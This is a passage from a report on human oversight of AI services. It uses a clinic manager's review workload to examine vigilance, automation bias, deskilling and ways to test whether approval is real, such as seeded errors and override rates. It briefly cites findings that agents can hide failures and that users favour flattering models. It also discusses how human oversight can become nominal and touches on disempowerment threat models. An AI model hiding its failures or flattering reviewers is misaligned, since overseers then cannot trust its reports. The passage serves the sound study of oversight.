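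Debate is a more elaborate form of help, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less expert judge decides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people judged questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries that called for expert knowledge. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, which is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.028). Judges who were less confident at the start gained more, and those who were highly confident afterwards were more often right. Accuracy on related subtopics went from 50.6% to 58.4%, which the paper describes as the benefit carrying over, but with a *p*-value of 1.0 this result is no evidence of a gain.

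This is encouraging, but people were still wrong more than 40% of the time after hearing both sides. The experiment also compared their answers only with their own earlier ones, so it doesn't show that debate beats simply asking a good model. *Confirmation bias* had noted in 2025 that no known published test had shown such an advantage with human judges and a modern frontier model. The debate experiment's title indicates that weaker AI models didn't correct themselves as people did, which counts against replacing the manager with a cheap AI judge.

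An AI critic can also steer the people it helps. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial with a paper submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The original reviewers had rated the paper 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people who worked from a single AI-written critique rated it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The average fell only from 5.75 to 5.25, but the disagreement almost vanished. The trial is too small to establish much, and the two groups were different people, but the pattern is what one would expect if the critique's choice of issues had shaped the participants' views. One participant went back to the manuscript and objected that the critique might itself be biased, whereas the AI rated its own critique 8 and detected no faults in it.

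If the clinic's manager and her deputy both approve a release after reading the same critique, their agreement is therefore worth much less than two separate judgments. It would help if one of them reviewed the work and wrote down a view before reading the critique.

Critics are weakest at judging which problems matter, a skill an integrator particularly needs from them. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* drew on 5,834 survey responses from the AAAI-26 trial and found that people considered the AI reviews helpful and preferred them to human reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. But the AI had difficulty ranking issues by significance, and its reviews were longer than readers wanted. Length is easy to limit, but if a critic can't rank its points, the limit may remove the one that mattered.

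### Passing hard problems up

Layers save the manager's attention by having someone else solve most problems first. The standard economic model comes from Garicano (2000), *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*. In the model, acquiring knowledge takes effort, and so does finding the person who can solve a given problem. It is therefore efficient for production workers to learn to solve the common, easy problems and pass the rest to specialists, who learn to solve the unusual ones. This keeps specialists off routine work and spares workers from learning about cases they will rarely meet.

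The gain can be very large. If services pass up a share *u* of their outputs, and each takes the manager *t* minutes, then *A* minutes of her attention support

*A*/(*ut*)

outputs. With 360 minutes, nine minutes a question and a tenth of outputs passed up, she can support 400 outputs a day instead of 40.

In Garicano's model, workers learn less and refer more problems upward when asking for help gets easier, and do the reverse when acquiring knowledge gets easier. AI can make both easier. A better pricing service handles more cases alone and refers fewer to the manager, but those are likely to be the difficult ones. If the share referred to her falls from 10% to 5% while the average time she needs for each question rises from nine minutes to 30, her capacity falls from 400 outputs to 240, even though the services have improved.

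Easy access to help also affects the manager. If she can put any question to an AI adviser with almost no effort, she becomes the worker in the model and the adviser becomes the specialist. She then has less reason to learn how the booking system works, and it gets harder for her to tell a good answer from one that only sounds plausible.

Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* surveys later work on such models and reports that early empirical studies had confirmed many of the main implications. Those studies concern organizations of people, though, and one of the model's assumptions matters a lot more for AI services. The model assumes that a worker either solves a problem correctly or recognizes that it is too hard and passes it on, so nobody gets a problem wrong while believing it was easy. Under this arrangement, confident mistakes are the kind least likely to reach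 the manager. If 1% of the outputs that the services keep are wrong, a manager supporting 400 outputs a day will have an average of 3.6 faulty ones go out daily without her seeing them.

There is a little evidence on whether current systems recognize hard problems. Anthropic's February study found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that these stops increased faster with complexity than human interruptions did. The most common reason for stopping, at 35% of stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. The agent therefore responds to difficulty in general, but the study warns that it may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. Nobody measured how often it should have stopped but didn't.

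Even if each service recognized every hard case in its own work, none would flag the problems that arise only when their work is combined. The privacy service found its rule easy to apply, and the reporting service had no trouble with its list. The difficulty arose only in combining the two, which was neither service's job, so neither had anything to report to the manager. An extra layer helps only if its job is to compare the services' work. A coordinating service could do that, but it would then settle some conflicts between aims without telling the manager, unless a rule required it to send her every case in which one service gets less than it asked for.

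### One day's attention

The clinic will probably need some of each method. The following budget illustrates a day with 40 outputs and 288 minutes of attention, an 80% load. Eight exceptions take 15 minutes each because they are harder than average, and a full check of any other output takes an average of 7.5 minutes.

| What the manager does | Outputs | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Checks every exception in full | 8 | 120 |
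| Checks a random sample of the rest in full | 4 | 30 |
| Reads only a summary | 28 | 28 |
| Examines closely linked outputs side by side | Drawn from all 40 | 60 |
| Answers questions that services pass up | Varies | 50 |

The manager properly checks 12 of the 40 outputs individually. The clinic's records should mark the other 28 as passed under the rule and name whoever set that rule. If she signs all 40 in the same way, nobody reading the log later can tell which ones she examined.

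## Why review gets worse under load, and what slows the decline

On the budget above, the clinic's manager checks 12 outputs in full each day. Even if she has enough time for them, the share of faults she catches can fall for five reasons. Her attention may fade during a long session, and she may overlook rare faults. She may rely on the services' pass marks when other work competes for her attention. If she only monitors, she can lose track of how the booking system works, and skills she no longer uses can decay. Most of the experiments on these effects used dials, simulators or X-ray images. They are a reasonable guide to what can go wrong when people review code and documents, but a poor guide to how large the effects will be.

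### Long sessions

During the Second World War, radar observers on British patrol aircraft missed more and more signs of German submarines as their watch went on, although they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked for a study, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth published his results in 1948. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev) describes the experiment. People watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one step a second, and reported when it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements. Some people watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break.

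Detection fell after the first 30 minutes and stayed low, but a break restored it fully. In another version, waiting for a phone call while watching the dial made people worse overall, but they improved sharply when the caller urged them to try harder. Telling people when to expect more signals made no difference. Shalev calls the decline drastic, while the review chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports a drop of about 10% after half an hour and a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. Many later studies found the same pattern.

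This may not apply to the manager. The review chapter also describes experiments by Adams and colleagues in which people monitored six to 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed signals throughout. In a different experiment, people who watched three displays at once got worse from the first signal. Reading a new deposit rule is more varied than watching a pointer, and the manager can reread a sentence, whereas the pointer's skipped step is gone after a second. Half an hour is a sensible starting point for her rather than a firm limit.

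In many of these studies, people remained just as able to tell a signal from a non-signal but became less willing to report signals, so false alarms fell along with correct detections. A likely explanation is that they had learned how rare the signals were.

### Faults that hardly ever appear

Rarity also causes people to miss targets even when they can look for as long as they like. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to find tools among overlapping objects in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. When tools appeared in one or two pictures in a hundred rather than half, the volunteers missed a much larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate in an artificial baggage-screening task rose fourfold when the share of pictures with a target fell from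 50% to 1%.

Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports a study in which radiologists read 100 breast X-rays, half of which showed cancer. They missed 12% of the cancers when they read the cases as a set, and 30% when the same cases were mixed into the hospital's ordinary work over many months. In ordinary North American screening, only three or four women in every thousand have cancer.

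How rare each type of fault is seems to matter, as well as how rare faults are overall. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analyzed a very large number of searches by people playing an airport-security game. Players found 92% of the banned items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Suppose 95 of every 100 faults at the clinic are common ones and five are very rare, and the manager catches each kind at the players' rates. She catches 89% of faults overall, which looks good, but only one or two of the five rare ones. Clashes between services, like the one between privacy and reporting, may well be among the rare faults.

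A reviewer can also miss something obvious because she is looking for something else. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, a 2016 review by Wolfe, describes an experiment in which radiologists searched lung scans for small white nodules. The experimenters had put a picture of a gorilla in one set of scans, and only four of the 24 radiologists reported it. The review also covers a better-documented problem, that people who have found one target are more likely to miss another. If the manager finds a wrong fee in a booking form and sends the form straight back, she may not notice that it also asks for data the clinic has promised not to collect.

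Some of the extra misses are reasonable. Let *p* be the share of outputs that have a fault, *C* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Let *L* be how many times likelier the signs she sees would be in a faulty output than in a sound one. Sending the output back has the lower expected cost when

*L* > ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (*C*/*M*).

Suppose a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm. If 5% of outputs are faulty, she should send back anything with *L* above 0.19, so even weak signs are enough. If only 0.5% are faulty, *L* has to be above about 2, and she should let through some doubtful cases that she would have sent back at the 5% rate. These thresholds work only if she weighs the costs correctly. She will probably demand too much evidence, because she hears about every false alarm the same day and may never hear about a miss.

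According to Wolfe's review, this change in standards is an important part of the explanation, but not all of it. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention, which is not a sensible response to rarity.

### Trusting the machine while doing something else

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Complacency, a related problem, is the tendency to monitor a machine too little because one expects it to work. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research on both and concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. In a typical experiment, people had to notice when an automatic system that monitored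 a set of gauges failed. Those who also had to do other tasks by hand missed many more failures than those who had nothing else to do. Complacency affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice didn't remove it.

The manager's working day is much like the harder version of this experiment. She has questions to answer, outputs to compare and phone calls to take, and nothing visibly goes wrong if she accepts a pass mark from the testing service. It makes sense for her to give most of her attention to work that will stop without her, and this causes trouble only when a pass mark is wrong.

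*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites evidence that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. At the clinic, every output reaches her with the service's own verdict attached.

### Monitoring instead of deciding

People who only monitor a process tend to know less about its current state than people who are running it. *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) describes an experiment in which people made navigation decisions with a computer adviser that later failed. The adviser took over more of the decision in some conditions than in others. After it failed, people who understood the situation less well took longer to decide on their own. Those who had kept more control understood the situation better, and Endsley and Kiris thought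 the most likely reason was that people with less control had shifted from active to passive processing.

Unlike complacency, this can affect a manager who looks at everything. Suppose she has read and approved every change to the deposit rules for three months, and then the pricing service starts charging some patients twice. She never had to work out how the rules fit together, so she may need an hour to find the cause. If she had chosen between two versions of each rule, she would probably know where to look.

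### Losing the skill

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes away the routine work that keeps people skilled but leaves them responsible for the unusual cases, which need the most skill. The usual examples were pilots and plant operators. There is now some evidence from people who work with AI, but it conflicts.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors who examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centers began using an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen, but only on some days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found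 at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), with a 95% confidence interval for the drop of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

The fall may have other causes. The study was not randomized, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as possible explanations. The doctors may also have been busier after the AI arrived, since the study includes 795 examinations from before and 1,382 from afterwards (648 without AI and 734 with it). If these counts reflect the doctors' workload, tiredness or hurry could explain part of the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that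 AI alone was responsible. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the growths the doctors missed were probably mostly the less dangerous ones.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no lasting drop in the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Thirteen Norwegian doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, and carried out 5,013 examinations in all.

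| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's result after AI differed significantly from its result before. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise, so a moderate loss is still possible. The Polish estimate was a 31% fall, though for a different measure. The less experienced doctors had gained about 17 more months of practice by the third phase, which could have hidden some loss.

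The two results may both be right. The Polish doctors still used AI on some days and worked without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once people work without the system for a while. They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unassisted detection did not decline after AI was introduced. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared only six doctors and reports that those who trained with AI did better later.

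Loss of skill over a few months is a real possibility, but far from certain. The manager may lose more skill than the doctors, because a doctor whose AI system marks growths still has to steer the camera and look, while a service that writes a whole data-retention rule leaves the manager much less to practice on.

### When the services improve

Better AI makes faults rarer, so the manager gets less practice at finding and fixing them. It also gives her good reason to trust the services and lets them run longer without her, so complacency and loss of awareness are likely to get worse too. The effect on her attention during a session is less clear. According to the review chapter, attention depends heavily on how fast items arrive, so it should get worse mainly if better services also deliver more items.

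But the services are also making fewer mistakes. The example below covers 10,000 outputs that the manager has checked in full. The first two catch rates come from the radiologists in Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe's study, and the third is a guess at how much further loss of practice might lower the rate.

| Situation | Faults | Catch rate | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current services, 5% faulty | 500 | 88% | 440 | 60 |
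| Better services, 0.5% faulty | 50 | 70% | 35 | 15 |
| Better services, manager out of practice | 50 | 60% | 30 | 20 |

The manager has become a worse reviewer, but patients are still much better off because 15 or 20 faults reach them instead of 60. A falling catch rate alone doesn't show that the arrangement as a whole is getting less safe.

Smaller improvements can increase the number of missed faults. If the fault rate only halved, to 2.5%, and the catch rate still fell to 70%, the manager would miss 75 faults in 10,000 outputs instead of the current 60. Once the services produce fewer than 60 faults in 10,000 outputs, or 0.6%, fewer must get through than before, even if she catches none of them.

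Lack of practice becomes a problem when conditions change. At 12 full checks a day, the manager used to find a real fault about every second day. With the better services and a 70% catch rate, she finds one every 24 working days. Suppose an update then breaks one of the services and the fault rate returns to 5%. If she catches 60% of the faults, she will miss 200 in 10,000 outputs, more than three times as many as before the services improved. Her catch rate may not recover as soon as faults become common again. In several studies covered in the review chapter, people who had trained with frequent signals later did better than those who had trained with rare ones, however frequent the signals were in the later test.

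Reviewers also spend more time per fault caught when the services are better. At nine minutes a check, 10,000 checks take 1,500 hours, or about 3.4 hours for each fault caught with the current services and 43 hours with the better ones. A director who sees the second figure will reasonably ask why the clinic still pays for the checks. The answer depends on how much harm the remaining faults do and how likely a sudden increase in faults is.

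### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and Ghosh, of the AI company Hugging Face, and Passi, of the research institute Data & Society, combine several of these effects in a position paper published in August 2026. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". AI agents produce more plans, actions and explanations than a person can follow, so people fall back on quick judgments. Because people approve work instead of doing it, they also practice critical thinking less and lose skill and awareness. They are then least able to step in when an unusual failure makes intervention most important.

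Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and they often judge deployed agents by whether users accept the work. A tired reviewer may approve a doubtful plan because it reads well, when an alert one might have held it up. If developers count that approval as success, training could favor confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, which would weaken review further. Drexler has a similar worry about advisers whose developers reward them for persuading people, but here the reviewer also becomes easier to persuade over time.

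The paper contains no new experiment, and the evidence it collects supports some steps of its argument better than others. It makes a good case that people rely too much on AI and take shortcuts when they review its work. It cites research by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers assumed that a coding agent would follow its plan, and that code was correct if it passed its unit tests (automatic tests of small parts). The developers also grew distant from the code they had to review, which made even simple problems hard to find and fix.

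Showing that overseeing AI makes people perform worse requires evidence about the same people over time, because developers who take shortcuts with an agent may have already taken similar ones with colleagues' code. Much of the paper's evidence on decline comes from self-reports or from people using AI for their own work, such as writing essays. The colonoscopy studies are closer to what is needed because they measured performance before and after, but they concern doctors using an AI aid, and their results conflict.

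The link to training is an inference, and Mitchell and colleagues call it a "potential" feedback loop. They cite findings that users prefer and trust models that flatter them, and that agents can hide failures. These findings make the loop plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues give no case in which careless approvals made a later model harder to oversee. They also note that developers increasingly use AI feedback instead of human feedback, and take this as a further reason not to rely on human feedback to correct models. But it also means that tired reviewers may have less influence on training than the argument assumes.

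They respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorize, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Agents are harder to adapt to, but that doesn't show that adaptation will fail. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but point out that explanations can be wrong, can anchor the reader's judgment and don't help someone who is exhausted.

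They also reject the idea that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, since nobody has demonstrated AI that reliable. That seems right, but they pay much less attention to the possibility, shown in the table above, that total harm falls even though the reviewer gets worse.

Other evidence about people who review agents does not clearly show a steady decline. In Anthropic's data, experienced users of its coding agent interrupted it more often than beginners did. At the company He and colleagues studied, the median reviewer commented on about as many changes a month as before, although silent approvals doubled. Neither result shows that people caught the faults that mattered. Testers in Anthropic's experiment let most of the dangerous commands through, which suggests that performance can be poor from the start. Mitchell and colleagues call for more research on how these abilities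 change in different workplaces.

### What helps, and what it costs

Mitchell and colleagues collect several remedies, including breaks, rotation, deliberate friction, forming a view before seeing the AI's, and regular work without AI. They don't test them, and the evidence from other sources varies a great deal. The figures below estimate how much time each remedy would take at the clinic, based on the manager's 288 minutes of planned work a day.

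**Session limits** have the best experimental support, since a half-hour break fully restored performance in Mackworth's test. They can also add almost no time to the day. The manager's 178 minutes of daily full checks and summaries make about six half-hour sessions, and she can do most of her hour of fitting and 50 minutes of questions between them. But Mackworth gave people a break from the task, and other demanding work may not restore attention as well as rest does.

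**Rotation** should help for the same reason and also keeps a second person familiar with the work. Its main drawback is the time spent explaining what is pending. If the manager and a deputy swap places every week and each handover takes an hour, each of them spends an average of 12 minutes per working day on handovers. Details will also get lost, such as the reason reminders omit the department's name, unless both keep the written record up to date.

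**Deliberate friction** means making approval harder so that people have to think. A plain delay is the easiest kind to build and probably the least useful. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list delays among several failed attempts to stop people missing rare targets. Showing people which parts of a picture they hadn't looked at didn't help either. A question such as "What assumption does this approval rest on?" at least requires an answer about the work. If each answer takes a minute, the manager would spend eight minutes a day on her eight exceptions. If the clinic requires an answer for all 40 outputs, she will probably start pasting in the same one. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, so vendors have little reason to offer them.

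**Forming a view first** directly addresses anchoring. The manager can't judge a new booking form before seeing it, but when a change affects data retention, she can write down what else it ought to affect before she reads the service's explanation and pass mark. If she had written "staff lists that use old records", she might have caught the clash with reporting. At two minutes for each exception, this takes only 16 minutes a day, and it leaves a useful record. The case for it rests on research into anchoring, though, not on trials with people who manage AI services.

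**Practice on known faults** is the best-supported way to help reviewers catch rare ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven measures that Wolfe and colleagues tried in later experiments. Only bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a T among 11 L-like shapes. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 ordinary displays. Adding 50 displays with feedback, either together or spread out, improved detection in the original 250, and false alarms stayed rare.

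The improvement depended on what people practiced. When Becker and colleagues had people search for either a T or an O, practice helped most with the letter that appeared more often in the extra displays. Eye tracking suggested that practice directed people toward shapes like the practiced target but didn't make them search more of the display. Seeded errors in deposit rules are therefore unlikely to help the manager spot clashes over patients' records. She would need examples of the rare faults that worry her most, including pairs of outputs that are each correct but conflict with each other.

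One extra item for every five real ones would add two or three items a day to her 12 full checks, taking about 18 minutes. The students also took about 8% longer over displays with no target. The same slowdown would add nearly 13 minutes to her 150 minutes of full checks, bringing the total added time to about 31 minutes a day. Someone else has to prepare the inserted errors and make sure none reach patients. Using a second reviewer instead doubles the work for every check covered, and Becker and colleagues report conflicting results for it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

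**Regular hands-on work** would be worthwhile for awareness because it makes the manager find out how the parts currently connect, but it may not prevent loss of skill. She could write a deposit rule or trace a booking through the system herself for three hours every two weeks, an average of 18 minutes per working day. The Polish doctors did 47% of their later examinations without AI, and their detection rate still fell. If AI caused that fall, a few hours a fortnight may not be enough to prevent a similar one. The Norwegian results are more encouraging about recovery after a longer period without AI.

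Adopting everything except the plain delay and the second reviewer would take the manager about 85 more minutes a day. Her load would rise from 80% to about 104%, and the backlog would grow without limit. To stay at 80%, she would have to take on about 28 outputs a day instead of 40. She could start with well-timed sessions and a written view on each exception, which together take 16 minutes, and then add practice on the one or two rare faults that would harm patients most.

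## Testing whether approval is real

A clinic can arrange breaks, rotation and practice for its manager and still not know whether her approval makes any difference, because the log records the same signature either way. Her approval is nominal if the clinic would stop about as many bad results without her, so testing it means estimating how many it would stop if she were gone.

One way to test whether a manager's approval is real is to ask how many more faulty outputs would get through if a program that approves everything secretly replaced her. Suppose 100 faulty outputs a year get past the services' own checks, and nothing later in the process would catch them. With the program, all 100 reach patients. If only 40 reach patients with the manager, her catch rate is 60%. If 98 do, her approval is nominal, even if she carefully reviews each output for nine minutes.

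The replacement has to be secret because people act differently when they expect a check. A developer may take more care with a service if the manager will see its outputs, and a director may take less care with a release the manager has already signed. Both effects can occur even if the manager reads nothing, though the developer would probably stop taking extra care after finding that out.

A manager who rejected every tenth output unread would stop about 10% of the faulty ones. She should therefore stop faulty outputs clearly more often than sound ones, or her refusals are no better than chance. Her approval can also be real for one kind of fault and nominal for another. For example, she may catch nearly every wrong fee but have no chance of noticing a weak encryption setting. Because the definition concerns what happens when a result is bad, the clinic can't judge her approval from a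 month without faults.

### What a reviewer needs

To stop a bad result, the manager needs usable evidence, time, competence, authority to refuse and an available alternative. Evidence is usable if she can find the relevant fact in it. A 40-page log with a note on page 31 that the reporting service uses old names may be complete, but a one-line list of the affected services would help her far more. Her competence must also match the decision, because someone who knows the clinic thoroughly may still be unable to judge a database design.

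A manager can have the authority to refuse on paper but not in practice. If approving takes one click and refusing takes a written justification and a meeting with the director, the clinic is discouraging refusals. If the director has released the last three versions over the manager's objections, the manager has no real authority.

Whether a manager can realistically refuse a release depends partly on what happens if she does. Suppose flu-vaccination bookings open on Monday and she finds a serious fault on Sunday evening. If the previous version still works, she can hold the release. But if someone has already converted the database so that only the new version can read it, refusing means nobody can book, and she will probably approve the release despite the fault and hope to fix it later. Keeping the old version usable may do more for the quality of her approval than another hour of reading.

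Approval can be nominal if even one of the five conditions is missing. If each condition held for 80% of faulty outputs, independently of the others, all five would hold for only about 33%. Even when all five hold, the manager might not look at the output. Checking the conditions can therefore show in advance that approval can't work, but showing that it does work requires a test.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make a similar distinction on a much larger scale. They argue that handing consequential work to AI is not by itself permanent human disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. At the clinic, those would be a refusal that takes effect, an older version to go back to and a director who can change the rules.

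### A chief executive with an AI adviser

People often describe a person as "in the loop" if she can still intervene, without asking how often she would. A disagreement about this arose in the discussion under Richard Ngo's *Comments on CAIS* (2019), a critical response to Drexler's model. Ngo, who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, expected strong pressure to reduce human involvement for efficiency. He gave the example of a company that has no reason to keep its chief executive because she can't improve on an AI system's strategic advice.

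One commenter agreed about decisions that need a quick response, but expected people to stay in the loop for nearly all important ones. Chief executives would keep their jobs while AI advisers did most of the work. The commenter compared this to using Google Maps, basically always following the instructions but checking that the route doesn't, for example, use a closed road. Such a check need not slow a company down much, because the human "just needs to check that it makes sense", perhaps with help from other AI services.

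Ngo replied that this sense of "in the loop" is "irrelevant", because it means only that the AI acts on its own while a human stands ready to stop it. Ngo compared the AI's role to that of today's chief executives, and the humans' role to that of boards of directors. The commenter answered that people do have significant control over current chief executives, at least compared with a superintelligent system pursuing a long-term goal.

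By the definition above, the driver with the map is a real check on routes that lead to closed roads. She can see the barrier, has time to brake, knows what a barrier means, controls the wheel and can take another street. Suppose the map's route leads to a closed road on one trip in 500 and she turns around every time. She overrides the map on only 0.2% of trips, but she catches every fault of that kind. Her approval is nominal for slow routes, however, because she will follow a route through a town she doesn't know even if it takes ten minutes longer than necessary.

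The commenter is therefore right that light, infrequent intervention can be real, and Ngo goes too far if he means that it never matters. Boards sometimes dismiss chief executives, for example, and a stop button is very useful when the person in charge of it knows when to press it and stopping is safe.

But a closed road is an unusually easy fault to see. A chief executive could reject a plan to expand into a country where she knows the company has just lost its license. She would find it much harder to fault a plan that rests on an optimistic sales forecast, because the evidence against the forecast may exist only in the adviser's own analysis, and the plan will make sense whether or not the forecast is right. Other AI services may also help her, and if a critic system finds the flaw and could have blocked the plan without her, the catch should count as the critic's rather than hers.

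Ngo's objection is stronger on his main concern, whether a company run this way would behave like an agent with an open-ended goal. An executive who rejects one plan in a hundred may stop some disasters, but the adviser still largely determines the company's direction, even if she catches most of the bad plans. On whether her approval is nominal, however, neither side estimated how many bad plans she would stop, and an organization can measure this.

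### Reading times and override rates

The easiest test compares the time between opening an output and approving it with the shortest time in which anyone could read what the decision depends on. Suppose a decision about changing data retention depends on 1,200 words of text, and nobody at the clinic can read such text faster than 400 words a minute. Reading it would take at least three minutes, so a manager who approved the change after 20 seconds hadn't read it.

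The same calculation works for a whole day. Forty outputs averaging 600 essential words contain 24,000 essential words, which take at least an hour to read. If the manager approved all 40 in 15 minutes, she read at most a quarter of that text. If faults are spread evenly through it and she misses those in the parts she didn't read, her catch rate is at most 25%.

This test can expose nominal approval, but it can't show that approval is real. A page may stay open for nine minutes while the manager is on the phone, and if she knows the clinic is timing her, she can easily keep pages open longer. A short time isn't always a bad sign either. She may have read the change the day before, or she may be rejecting a form because she saw within two seconds that it had the wrong clinic's name at the top.

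The override rate, the share of outputs that the reviewer rejects or changes, is easy to obtain but also easy to misread, because it depends on how many outputs were faulty as well as how many faults the reviewer caught. Suppose a manager checks 1,000 outputs and correctly overrides five, a rate of 0.5%. If 20 outputs were faulty, she caught a quarter of them, but if only five were faulty, she caught them all.

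| Faulty outputs in 1,000 | Correct overrides | Override rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.5% | 100% |
| 10 | 5 | 0.5% | 50% |
| 20 | 5 | 0.5% | 25% |
| 50 | 5 | 0.5% | 10% |

If *f* is the share of faulty outputs, *c* the catch rate and *a* the share of sound outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects,

override rate = *fc* + (1 − *f*)*a*.

The override rate alone can't determine three unknowns. A manager who rejected every 200th output without looking would also have an override rate of 0.5%, and her catch rate would be 0.5% as well.

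This ambiguity matters most when the machine is nearly always right. The writer Cory Doctorow, quoted in Willison (2023), argued that the job of checking each decision and pressing a green button if it is correct inevitably becomes "just press the green button". An override rate close to zero fits his prediction, but it fits an alert reviewer with little to correct equally well.

The clinic can learn more by also counting faults that come to light later. If the manager correctly overrode five outputs and patients reported five other faults, her catch rate appears to be 50%. But if ten more faults are still undiscovered, it is really 25%. This estimate tends to be too high because some missed faults are never found. It also helps to separate important overrides from trivial ones, such as moving a comma, especially if a director has set a target for the override rate, since reviewers may make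 trivial changes to meet it.

### Seeded errors

Placing known errors among the real outputs removes the need to guess the fault rate, because whoever places them knows how many there are. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands used one such seeded error for each paid tester, so it measured the testers as a group and revealed very little about any one of them.

Suppose the clinic's manager catches 14 of 20 seeded errors. Her measured catch rate is 70%, but 20 is a small number. A standard formula for the 95% interval, due to the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

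(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the measured rate, *n* the number of seeds and *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 0.7 and *n* = 20, the interval runs from about 48% to 85%. With 56 caught out of 80, the rate is the same and the interval narrows to about 59% to 79%.

Twenty seeded errors are enough to detect nominal approval, because if the manager caught none of them, the upper end of the confidence interval for the catch rate would be only about 16%. They are too few to tell a good reviewer from an average one, or to detect a modest decline since last year.

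Her score also helps estimate how many real faults she is missing. Suppose she found 21 real faults over the same months. At a catch rate of 70%, there were about 30 in total and she missed about nine. The interval for her catch rate gives a range of roughly four to 23 missed faults. That range is wide, but the clinic could not estimate missed faults at all from the override rate.

The score depends on where the seeds go. The manager checks only 12 of her 40 daily outputs in full. If the seeds go only into those 12, a score of 70% measures how well she checks the outputs she reviews in full. If they go into all 40 at random, and she catches 70% of those she checks fully and none of the rest, the score is 21%. The 21% is closer to what patients experience, though a good rule for exceptions would raise it by sending her the outputs most likely to be faulty.

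Seeded faults have to be about as hard to find as real ones. An obvious error, such as a fee of 5,000 instead of 50, only tests whether the manager is paying any attention. The clinic can make realistic seeds by changing the details of recorded faults that got through. Seeds also have to be rare, because frequent ones give her practice and would probably raise her score above its usual level. A realistic test therefore can't be quick. With one seed among 60 full checks a week, 20 seeds take 20 weeks.

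The clinic should tell the manager that it uses seeds, but not when. Secret testing would damage her trust in the people she works with, and she would find out anyway the first time someone withdrew an output she had just approved. The clinic should also count how many sound outputs she rejects over the same period, because someone who rejects 70% of outputs at random will catch about 14 seeds in 20.

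A seeded error can test whether a manager has the authority to stop a release, as well as whether she is paying attention. If the person running the test reveals it as soon as she objects, the clinic learns only that she noticed the error. Letting her refusal go through the normal process also shows whether the release stops or somebody talks her out of refusing because the deadline is tomorrow.

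### Seeded conflicts

An integrator can score well on all of this and still miss conflicts between outputs that are each correct, so the clinic also has to plant such conflicts.

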